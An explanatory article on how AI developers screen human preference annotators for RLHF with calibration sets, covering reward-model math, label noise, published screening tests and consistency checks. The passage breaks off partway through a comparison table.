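# Calibration sets for screening preference annotators before production RLHF work

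## Preference labelling and the test that comes before it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. An annotator, a person paid to judge model responses, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which response people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then applied RLHF. Annotators preferred the responses of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

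Many developers give annotators a calibration set before letting them start production work, the labelling that feeds the training data. A calibration set is a small set of preference pairs with settled answers. Developers use it to decide who may do production work and to teach annotators the rules of judging.

### One pair, from prompt to reward

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses. For example, the prompt might be "In one sentence, tell a six-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A is a single sentence about air scattering the blue part of sunlight. Response B is three friendly, accurate paragraphs with an aside on sunsets.

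The annotator is supposed to judge by a rubric, the written rules that say what makes one response better than another. Real rubrics can run to many pages. Four ranked rules will do for the examples here:

1. Follow the instruction.
2. Be true.
3. Be safe.
4. Be no longer than needed.

The annotator works down the list and stops at the first rule on which one response does better. For the sky question that is rule 1, and the answer is A. Someone who goes by general impression may well pick B, which is warmer and has more content.

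Researchers choose how to rank the labelling rules, and their ranking affects the labels. Ouyang's team put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user requests something dangerous, the same annotator could correctly prefer one response when labelling training data and the other in the final evaluations.

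A preference record preserves very little of the annotator's judgement. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write the standard record as a prompt, two responses and a label that is either 1 or 0. An annotator who weighed the rules for five minutes and one who clicked at random leave records of the same form. A single sitting can also produce many records. Ouyang's team gave annotators between four and nine responses to rank, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

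The reward model takes in a prompt and one response and puts out a number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward is 3 for response A and 1 for response B. The difference is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability that an annotator picks A is 1/1.135, or 0.88. With a difference of 0.2 it is 0.55, and with no difference it is 0.5. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula gives high probabilities to the labels the annotators gave.

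If the rewards reflect careful judgement, the same formula also gives a pair's certainty, which is the probability that a careful annotator picks the response that most careful annotators pick. The sky pair has a certainty of 0.88, and a pair with a reward difference of 0.2 has a certainty of 0.55. On the second pair, a careful annotator misses the majority answer 45% of the time and a coin-tosser 50%, so a miss is little help in telling them apart. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that when a pair is evenly split, nobody can tell from the pick whether the annotator thought about it.

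### What a wrong label does

Reward model training has no way to discard a mistaken label. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the label. If the model already scores A two points above B, the loss is 0.13 for a label preferring A and 2.13 for a label preferring B, and the label for B produces an adjustment about seven times as large. The larger adjustment is appropriate when the label is right, because surprising labels carry the most information, but a mistaken label gets the same weight.

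Carelessness and misunderstanding do different damage, though. Liu and colleagues model the careless annotator by multiplying the reward difference in the formula by a commitment parameter between 0 and 1. In the sky pair, the annotator picks A 88% of the time at 1, 73% at 0.5, and 50% at 0. A is still the more likely choice at every setting above 0, so a large group of half-attentive annotators weakens the signal without reversing it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* cites theoretical work by Im and Li that similarly finds moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data is well structured.

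Suppose that half the annotators are perfectly attentive but believe that a fuller answer is always better, so they pick B every time. The share of labels for A falls to 44%, and the reward model learns to score three paragraphs above one sentence even when the request was for one sentence. No value of the commitment parameter between 0 and 1 describes these annotators, because they are working hard but applying the wrong rule.

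Something like this seems to have happened with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility. Annotators may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. The team did not test this explanation.

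A second annotator's label would catch some errors, but it adds cost. The InstructGPT project had about 40 contractors, but most comparisons received only one label, which the paper attributes to cost.

It is hard to measure how many labels in real datasets are wrong because there is no set of correct labels to check them against. Much of the research uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of its 321,600 samples, an estimated noise rate of 39%. *RLTHF* (2025) reports 25%, the share of pairs on which a trained model's choice differed from the human label. Careful people would surely disagree about some of those pairs, so neither figure is a count of mistakes.

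The trained model's performance is better evidence. RLTHF trained one language model on the original data and another on the same data with the suspect labels reversed. Both improved on the starting model, and the one trained on reversed labels improved more. This held for HH-RLHF and for a set of summary comparisons. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a language model did better when its reward model was trained only on the pairs classed as robust than when it was trained on the whole dataset. Since discarding pairs improved the result, at least some of the labels were doing harm.

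AI feedback now does part of this work, but people still do the rest. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for crowd workers, and also lists synthetic data from other models. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) describes contractors who write complex prompts and evaluate models' reasoning. AI judges may also depend on human work. Those in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) followed the human annotators' guideline and saw up to eight examples from a gold set, so a mistake in the human work can spread to the automated labels.

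### What a calibration set is, and what it resembles

A calibration set consists of preference pairs and an answer key, which gives the settled answer to each pair and the reason for it. The annotator picks a response from each pair, and the team compares the picks with the key. Settling these answers is difficult because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, preference data comes with no ground-truth label. The test also requires the developer to choose what people judge. Cai and Li note that it therefore can't be used with ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes pick between two responses to their own questions, because the platform does not control what they ask.

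Attention checks are one of several tools that resemble calibration sets. An attention check replaces the question with an instruction, such as "select response 2". It detects annotators who are not reading, but not those who favour long answers.

Liu and colleagues compared such checks with real preference pairs whose answers were close to certain, using 90 annotators on Prolific, an online platform for data work. For each kind of check, they measured how much more accurately annotators who passed every check answered the remaining questions than those who missed at least one. The gap was wider when the checks were real pairs. The sample was small, and the checks were placed within the work, so the result is only indirect evidence about a test given beforehand. It is still what one would expect, because reading an instruction and judging a response are different skills.

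The real pairs in that experiment were hidden gold questions, pairs with settled answers that a team mixes unmarked into production work. A calibration set can contain the same pairs, but the two differ in timing and in what the annotator knows. Hidden gold questions appear when the annotator's labels are already entering the dataset, and a team can use them only for monitoring, because explaining the answers would reveal which questions are gold. They can, however, detect drift, a gradual change in how an annotator applies the rubric, which a test on the first day cannot. Terminology varies. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, use "gold standard questions" for any questions with known answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends "calibration tasks" against drift, which must mean tasks that annotators repeat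 during production.

A worked example in the instructions shows the pair, the right answer and the reason together, so neither the annotator nor the team finds out whether the annotator would have answered correctly. A calibration question requires the annotator to answer first. If the team then shows the reason, the question can also teach the annotator as a worked example does.

"Calibration" has a different meaning in machine learning, where a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, if it gives a response an 80% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that response in about 80% of such pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses the word in this sense for a reward model that becomes less confident when a preference is subtle. A calibration set instead tests annotators, who need not state any probabilities.

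### Agreement is not correctness

People are most likely to confuse the test with agreement between annotators, because agreement is easy to measure and needs no answer key. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two judges, or an annotator and the key, pick the same response. For example, a set might have ten pairs. In seven of them, the longer response is also the better one under the rubric. In the other three, the user asked for something short and only the shorter response complies. Ana, Ben and Chloe all believe fuller answers are better. Dev has learned rule 1.

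| | Answer key | Ana, Ben and Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary pairs | longer | longer | longer |
| Three pairs with a request for brevity | shorter | longer | shorter |
| Agreement with the key | | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Ana, Ben and Chloe agree with one another on every pair, while Dev agrees with each of them on only seven. A team that selected annotators by mutual agreement would keep those three and drop Dev, the only one who applies the rubric. A majority vote would put three wrong labels into the data, with Dev outvoted three to one each time. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn more generally that a majority vote can fail when only a handful of highly accurate workers have the right answer.

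A high agreement rate does not by itself show that annotators judge well, because people who share a simple habit also agree often. OpenAI chose the annotators who produced its training data partly by a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This difference is not enough to conclude that the test made things worse or that the untested group judged better.

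Even careful annotators will not agree on every pair. If a pair has certainty p, two careful annotators who judge independently agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the sky pair, at 0.88, that is 79%. An agreement rate of 72.6% could come from careful annotators if every pair had a certainty of about 0.84, or from less careful annotators on clearer pairs. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, and an answer key can do so only on pairs whose certainty is known to be high.

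Production work provides comparisons with an expert's judgement slowly, if at all. If an expert re-judges one production pair in fifty, an annotator has to label a thousand pairs to receive twenty verdicts, and by then those thousand labels are in the dataset. Twenty calibration questions give twenty verdicts before the annotator labels any production data. Getting the verdicts early is useful only if the annotator's behaviour on twenty chosen pairs, in a known test, carries over to the thousand that follow. The claims to test are that a small calibration set identifies suitable annotators sooner than production work does, and that annotators also learn the rubric from it.

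## Screening tests that AI developers have published

OpenAI and Meta published three detailed descriptions of screening tests for annotators in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI described one test for InstructGPT and another for PRM800K, a mathematics dataset, and Meta described a series of four for its Llama 2 models. Both companies compared candidates' answers with those of their own staff and set pass marks ranging from 75% to 87% agreement. The descriptions contain no evidence that the tests picked better annotators.

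### Matching the researchers' judgements

Earlier RLHF projects had mostly dealt with summaries. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed people to judge responses to almost anything a user might type, including sensitive requests, so they looked for annotators who could recognise sensitive content and respond to it well. They found candidates through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators, and compared them on four criteria:

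1. **Flagging sensitive speech.** Candidates marked prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had labelled the same texts and measured agreement.
2. **Ranking responses.** Candidates ranked several responses to a real user's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
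3. **Writing.** Candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. **Self-assessment.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The team wanted broad coverage but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

The ranking exercise comes closest to a calibration set. The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on rankings and an average writing score of 6 out of 7. The self-assessment had no right answers, so they made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results. A candidate with 73% on rankings and an unusual range of cultural knowledge could presumably still be selected.

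The 75% threshold for rankings is also ambiguous, because the description of the test does not explain how to score a ranking. Suppose the researchers rank four responses A, B, C, D and a candidate ranks them A, B, D, C. The candidate has five of the six possible pairs in the right order, which is 83%. Counting the responses in the right position gives 50%, and counting only perfect rankings gives zero, so the candidate would pass only if the test scores pairs. Pairwise scoring is most likely, because the team split rankings into pairs to train the reward model, but this is a guess.

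The researchers kept revising their instructions during the project, partly because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. Such revisions can make an answer key written for the first version of a rubric out of date, and an annotator who passed a test scored with the old key may not know the new rules.

Meta screened annotators for Llama 2 with four tests. The first covered language skills in three timed sections and took 50 minutes. Candidates needed 90% on the first section to continue and an average of 4 on the other two. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, along with two writing exercises. To pass, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for writing. The third test had 31 questions, in which candidates graded single answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt. They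 passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26. In the fourth, candidates chose at least 6 of 18 prompts and wrote responses to them. Meta's staff graded the responses by hand, and candidates needed an average above 4 to pass.

More than 26 out of 31 means at least 27, or 87%, the highest agreement threshold in any of the three descriptions. To build the answer key for that test, Meta collected responses from different team members, but it does not explain how it chose one answer when they differed. The 80% threshold is also slightly ambiguous. It requires 34 correct answers if all 42 questions count, or 32 if the 42 include the two writing exercises and Meta scored those separately.

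A bigger uncertainty is whether the people who labelled preferences took these tests. Meta used them to choose annotators for several kinds of data collection, including writing example answers for the model to imitate. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' public documents, treats all four tests as part of the writing work and concludes that outsiders cannot know whether they applied to preference labelling. That reading may be too strict, since the tests included ranking answers to the same prompt, which is what preference annotators do. But Meta never confirms that the tests were given to the annotators who made its Llama 2 comparisons, which Chalkidis counts at about 1.4 million.

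### Marking mathematics step by step

OpenAI's PRM800K, from 2023, has the clearest entry rule of the three, but its annotators did a different job. They read model-written mathematical solutions and marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress towards the answer, and everything else is negative. In one published record, the problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The solution's third step claims that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, but 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. The annotator marked the first two steps neutral and the third negative.

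Before the main phase of the project, OpenAI required every annotator to work through 30 solutions in which researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. It admitted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, or on at least 23 of the 30 solutions if agreement was measured per solution. The requirement did not apply to an earlier phase, which produced about 5% of the labels.

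OpenAI kept testing annotators after admitting them. The main phase ran in ten rounds, and in each round OpenAI chose another 10 to 20 problems as hidden gold questions and served them at random during the work. That makes 100 to 200 gold questions over the whole phase, several times the length of the entry test. OpenAI removed annotators whose work fell too far in quality and used the results to write teaching material about common mistakes.

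Explaining the answer to a hidden gold question normally reveals that it is a test question, but OpenAI chose new ones each round, so the old ones no longer needed to stay hidden. Of the three descriptions, only this one links control question results to teaching.

A similar test for preferences would have a less reliable answer key, because no calculation shows whether a response hedges too much or includes more detail than the user needed. In math, anyone can check that 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000, and OpenAI also gave annotators the correct final answer to each problem.

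### The tests side by side

NVIDIA hired about 200 annotators in the United States through Scale AI for its HelpSteer dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *HelpSteer*). Candidates completed preliminary assignments, including an assessment of their English, and then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later NVIDIA paper (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), adds that only people who passed could join the project.

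HelpSteer's annotators rated each response separately, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A test on 35 responses could therefore produce 175 ratings, whereas a test on 35 preference pairs would produce 35 choices. The extra ratings add less information than the same number of independent ratings would, because they overlap. In the finished dataset, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.85, so someone who misjudged one would often misjudge the other.

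| Test | What candidates did | Questions | Who set the key | Pass mark | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers, assessed themselves | Not stated | Researchers | Soft cut-offs: 75% on flagging, 75% on rankings, 6 of 7 for writing | Subjective final choice |
| Llama 2, second test (2023) | Answered questions on sensitive topics, ranked answers, wrote two answers | 42 | Meta's team | 80% agreement, 4 of 5 for writing | The 31-question test |
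| Llama 2, third test (2023) | Graded and ranked answers | 31 | Several team members | At least 27 correct | A writing test |
| PRM800K (2023) | Marked steps in mathematical solutions | 30 | Researchers | 75% agreement | 10 to 20 control questions per round |
| HelpSteer (2023) | Rated single responses | 35 | Not given | Not given | At least two human reviews of each annotation |

OpenAI and Meta both used their own staff's judgement as the standard. This is reasonable when the aim is to find people who will apply the developer's rubric, and Ouyang's team acknowledged that its data partly reflected its own preferences. But a mismatch counts against the candidate even when the researcher made the mistake, and researchers also disagree with one another.

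The pass marks alone do not show which test was strictest, because none of the developers reports how clear its questions were. If careful annotators pick the majority answer 95% of the time on a set of pairs, they will clear a pass mark of 87% fairly comfortably. On pairs where they pick it only 75% of the time, many will fail even the lower pass mark.

The developers also don't explain why they chose these lengths and pass marks. Those that report the number of questions used between 30 and 42. That range might reflect experience, or just how long candidates will tolerate a test. With so few questions, luck decides a fair number of results.

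The screening tests for InstructGPT and Llama 2 covered writing as well as judging. A combined test made sense for InstructGPT because its annotators did both jobs. If a project that needs only preference labels used a combined test, it would lose good judges who write poorly, and it would have to pay someone to score the writing.

### Other ways of choosing annotators

Anthropic screened annotators much more lightly for HH-RLHF, which it released in 2022. According to Chalkidis, the company mainly hired US workers with a "master" qualification on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept those who did the most work. It did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. It mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping that a varied crowd would produce varied and useful data.

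Under that policy, Anthropic deliberately set no rubric for deciding which response was better, so it had little basis for writing an answer key.

It is unclear whether the lack of a screening test contributed to the high estimated noise rates in HH-RLHF. Wang and colleagues attribute the low quality of early preference datasets, including this one, to weak models, limited quality controls on annotators, or both. These causes are hard to separate afterwards, because even carefully chosen annotators can find it difficult to rank two poor responses to the same prompt. To test the effect of screening, a screened group would have to label the same pairs.

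A more recent project checked annotators' effort instead of their agreement with an answer key. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that every annotator for the Community Alignment dataset first completed ten practice conversations with the same structure as the real work. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and the team removed anyone who failed two or more. The team also audited over 1,000 conversations and let a group of tasks move to production only when at least 85% of the written feedback was of medium or high quality.

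An answer key based on the researchers' preferences would conflict with a project's aim of pluralism, so this design is understandable. It still has the usual weakness of attention checks, and the tests may have screened out few people at the start. If the 9.4% rate applies to the ten practice tasks, a typical annotator saw about one test during practice, but removal required two failures.

The team continued checking during production, when annotators had to justify 28% of their choices in writing. Over the whole programme, it removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple checks, including some who copied and pasted feedback or seemed to be using AI to write it. This figure is unusually concrete, but it combines failures in training and production, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for training alone.

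NVIDIA's later datasets relied heavily on filtering annotations after they were collected. For HelpSteer2 (2024), about 1,000 annotators supplied up to five annotations per sample, and the team kept the three that agreed most. It then removed about 10% of samples because the remaining annotations still differed too much. HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) applied a similar filter to annotations from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Specialists qualified through their background: a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages.

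Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the resulting dataset, which is very high agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but the filtering alone could account for much of the agreement. Annotators rated each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). If five annotators choose −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the filter keeps only 2, 2 and 3, which are close enough for the sample to stay in the dataset. The kappa then excludes the ratings of the two annotators who preferred the first response.

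The filter would discard the correct labels of Dev, the outvoted annotator in the earlier example, as readily as careless ones. A degree, when used as an entry requirement, is good evidence that someone can check a chemistry answer but weak evidence that they will prefer one sentence to three paragraphs when the user asked for one sentence.

Developers may not know exactly what preparation their annotators received. For HelpSteer3, Scale AI managed the annotators who worked on general questions, science and code, and these annotators tended to say that one response was clearly better. Those who worked on other languages through a second company, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements, but also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If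 the first explanation is right, the vendor supplied part of the standard that its annotators applied.

### What the documents leave out

Chalkidis examined public documents for six model families, up to GPT-5 in August 2025: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One person graded each family's documents from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information) on ten questions, one of which was how the developer hired, selected and prepared annotators. The gaps in information about annotators are clear even without the grades. The information stops after InstructGPT for GPT and after Llama 2 for Llama. In the Claude 3 and 4 documents, Anthropic says that outside platforms engage and manage the workers, and lists the workers' tasks. Google's Gemini documents contain general statements about diversity and good practice, and the Gemma and Qwen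 documents have nothing on the subject.

Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the lack of detail: developers now write more about reasoning and new capabilities, they may have had little new to report about human feedback, and they rely more on AI feedback. Chalkidis also does not rule out commercial secrecy. Crowd workers still select preferences for Anthropic's 2026 models, so the lack of detail does not mean that the work has ended.

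Even in the early descriptions, those for InstructGPT, Llama 2 and PRM800K, the developers do not report how many candidates took the tests, how many failed, or how test scores compared with the quality of later work. They also do not mention showing candidates the right answers afterwards. The closest result is OpenAI's comparison of agreement rates among screened and unscreened annotators, but this cannot show which group judged better.

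PRM800K could fill part of this gap. OpenAI released the raw labels with an anonymous identifier for each annotator, and the records mark which questions belonged to the entry test and which were later controls. Other researchers could check whether annotators who did well on the first 30 questions also did well on the controls months or rounds later. The documented record format has no field for the original researchers' own marks, so anyone doing this would first have to rebuild the answer key by checking the mathematics.

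## What makes an answer to a preference question correct

The answer to a preference question can't be calculated, so a team writing an answer key has to decide for each pair why one response is correct. Some possible reasons are too weak to justify rejecting a candidate.

### Four grounds for an answer

The correct answer to a preference question is easiest to defend when one response has a fault that anyone can check. Suppose a user asks in which year the Berlin Wall fell. Response A gives 1989, and response B gives 1991 and adds a sentence about the protests. Both follow the instruction, but B breaks rule 2 of the example rubric, "be true", and anyone can confirm the date in an encyclopedia. Similarly, if a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers and one version crashes on every list, anyone can find the fault by running both. The fault must also matter under the rubric.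 A misspelled word is easy to check, but none of the four example rules mentions spelling.

A rubric rule can determine the correct answer even when neither response contains an error. In the sky pair, both responses are accurate, and rule 1 determines the answer. Another developer's rubric could make the opposite answer correct.

Sometimes no rule separates the responses, but experts who judge independently still agree. For example, two explanations of why bond prices fall when interest rates rise might be equally accurate and equally long, but one opens with a worked example and the other with a definition. If nine of ten economics teachers independently prefer the one with the worked example, it is probably the better explanation. But a candidate who picks the other has broken no rule, and one of the ten teachers made the same choice.

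The weakest ground for calling an answer correct is the team's taste. For example, a team that dislikes puns might choose between two equally suitable birthday messages by rejecting the one with a pun. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) openly relied on their own judgement. They trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts and defined the task as producing summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments". Their rubric listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and gave more weight to those near the top. They also warned annotators that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another and that annotators would learn how to do this through practice and feedback, so a good part of the standard was never written down.

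Only a checkable fault or a written rule can justify rejecting a candidate, and only if the candidate had the rubric and the means to check. Expert consensus and team taste can become fair grounds if the team turns them into written rules and shows them to candidates. When nine in ten experts agree, they can usually explain why, and the team can write the rule from that reason. Even an odd rule, such as "No puns in birthday messages", is fair to test if candidates have read it.

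Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, is more permissive about testing annotators on questions of taste, depending on their role. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have authority of their own as a representative group whose choices count because of who its members are. If their role is to extend the designers' judgement, it makes sense to test them against the designers' answers and remove those who diverge too much, even when the answers are purely a matter of taste. Coyne advises against using the designers' answers this way when the aim is to learn a population's preferences or to give annotators authority.

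A developer can set its own preferences, but a screening question is a poor test if it depends on a preference the developer hasn't written down. If the developer dislikes puns but hasn't told annotators, those who would have followed an instruction to avoid puns fail along with those who would have ignored it.

### Whether there is anything to get right

The obvious objection to any answer key is that a preference is a fact about the person who has it. On this view, if Ana likes long answers, it makes little sense to mark her wrong for choosing one. *How Humans Help LLMs* similarly argues that annotators can legitimately want different things from a response, so an unexpected label does not prove that anyone made a mistake.

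This is a good objection to asking annotators which response they like better. It does not apply if they are asked which response is better under the rubric, as they should be in a calibration set. Annotators can apply a rubric correctly even if they disagree with it, just as a football referee can correctly apply an offside rule he dislikes.

Many projects leave annotators unsure which of the two questions they are answering. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, whose annotators had to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. An annotator could take this to mean applying company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Coyne suggests that such unclear instructions may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low.

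Even a clear rubric can't settle every disagreement between annotators. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, arrange labelling tasks on a scale of subjectivity. At one end are tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement means someone made a mistake. Describing a picture is in the middle, because guidelines can define the task well and still leave some reasonable disagreement. At the other end are tasks such as identifying sexist language, which draw on people's beliefs and experiences, and Kraus and Kroll want researchers to keep the disagreement on these tasks as data. One preference test can cover the whole scale. Annotators may have to check whether a response is under 50 words and also judge whether it sounds condescending, which depends a lot on the reader.

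Forcing strict rules onto subjective questions can also go wrong. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA, concentrating on high agreement, sorted television programmes by how violent they were and put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime show. Few viewers would have accepted that grouping, even though the coders agreed on it. Similarly, an answer key can contain answers that few people would accept even if every answer follows from the rubric.

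### How often researchers match one another

The Reddit project shows how much careful people disagree on ordinary pairs. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries written by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. Annotators picked the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The team excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, so these figures leave out the closest calls.

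The researchers had defined the task, yet they disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the pairs. This matters more than the difference between 77% and 73%, which is too small, given the uncertainty, to show that annotators understood the researchers better than the researchers understood each other.

That would make a high pass mark unreasonable on pairs like these. Suppose a team tested annotators on ordinary summary pairs, using one researcher's choices as the key and the pass mark from Meta's third Llama 2 test, 27 out of 31 (87%). A colleague who matches that researcher 73% of the time would get about 23 right on average and, if the questions are independent, would have a 5% chance of passing. An annotator with a 77% match rate would have a 13% chance. Meta's questions may have been much clearer, so this is not evidence that its test had the same problem.

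Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied samples from one trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a sample from a simpler model and a human-written summary. Agreement reached about 95% on cases they had discussed with each other. Someone with a 95% match rate would pass the 31-question test 98% of the time.

Discussion therefore looks very valuable, though we can't tell from the figure why people changed their minds. One researcher may have pointed out a detail the other had missed, or may simply have been more insistent. Combining separate votes helped less. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

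Practice does not remove the disagreement either. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, studied six trained annotators at Google who had judged summaries for at least six months. When they chose the best of five summaries for each document, their average kappa was 0.59, and pairs of annotators ranged from below 0.4 to 0.74. With a new interface that asked for a ranked list of the best summaries, the average fell to 0.46. Their unfamiliarity with the new tool may explain part of the drop, but it would still be unwise to reuse an answer key after changing the question format.

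### Checking annotators without a key

Because answer keys are hard to justify, a team might instead show an annotator the same pair twice and see whether the answer changes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such checks are needed because many labels do not reflect genuine preferences. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to give one. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. A constructed preference is one that people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A measurement artifact is a response produced by a failure of the procedure, such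 as the scores of 47 and 1 given to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. A genuine preference, the fourth kind, should stay fairly stable.

Their four consistency checks look for answers that change when they shouldn't:

- over time, by repeating the same item
- with wording, by asking for the same thing in different words
- with order, by swapping the two responses
- across items, by comparing answers to different questions about the same value

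The examples above come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model replies. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels depend on the researchers' reading of each exchange. The researchers also looked only at inconsistent answers, so the counts do not show how common each kind is overall.

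Researchers tested the effect of wording using data from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people rated how harmful prompts were. On prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix describes a split at the median, so the filter removed half of the annotators and not just a few extreme ones. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with draws from the whole group, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when they drew from the more consistent half and on 11 when they drew from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to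 18.6%.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, relative to random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. An annotator who carefully separated mild from severe prompts about self-harm could therefore look inconsistent, while one who gave them all 95 would look consistent. This could partly explain why the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful. The result is good evidence that the choice of annotators changes the labels, but not that the filtered labels are better. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

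*How Humans Help LLMs* makes the strongest case for repeated pairs. It models an annotator as judging some share of pairs carefully and guessing on the rest, and examines how easily a team can distinguish someone who is always careful from someone who is careful only 80% of the time.

Suppose an expert checks an annotator's work, and both judge pairs with a certainty of 0.88. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 79% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 73% of the time. At a certainty of 0.55, the figures are 50.5% and 50.4%, so the expert's check is nearly useless. Repeated pairs allow a comparison with the annotator's own first answer instead of the expert's. If careful people repeat their choice 95% of the time, an annotator who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats it 86% of the time. In this model, that gap is the same for clear and close pairs.

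The paper used preference models to approximate the true probabilities in four preference datasets, then estimated how many pairs an expert would have to inspect per annotator to reach a reasonable error rate. For three datasets, the estimate was roughly 100 to 500 pairs, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth contained mostly clear pairs and needed far fewer. A company that could pay experts to inspect so many pairs could have them do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

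Real people probably repeat themselves less reliably on close pairs than in the model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The participants were expressing personal preferences and could also answer "about the same", so annotators with a rubric and a forced choice might be more consistent. But if careful annotators also waver on close pairs, repeated pairs lose some of their advantage where expert checks are weakest.

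A more serious problem is that the model treats all bad work as guessing. The table shows the results for other faults, ignoring occasional slips. It uses the earlier ten-pair set, in which Ana always prefers the longer response and Dev applies the rubric, and assumes half the correct responses are on the left.

| Annotator | Same answer when the pair returns | Same answer when the order is swapped | Agreement with the key |
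|---|---|---|---|
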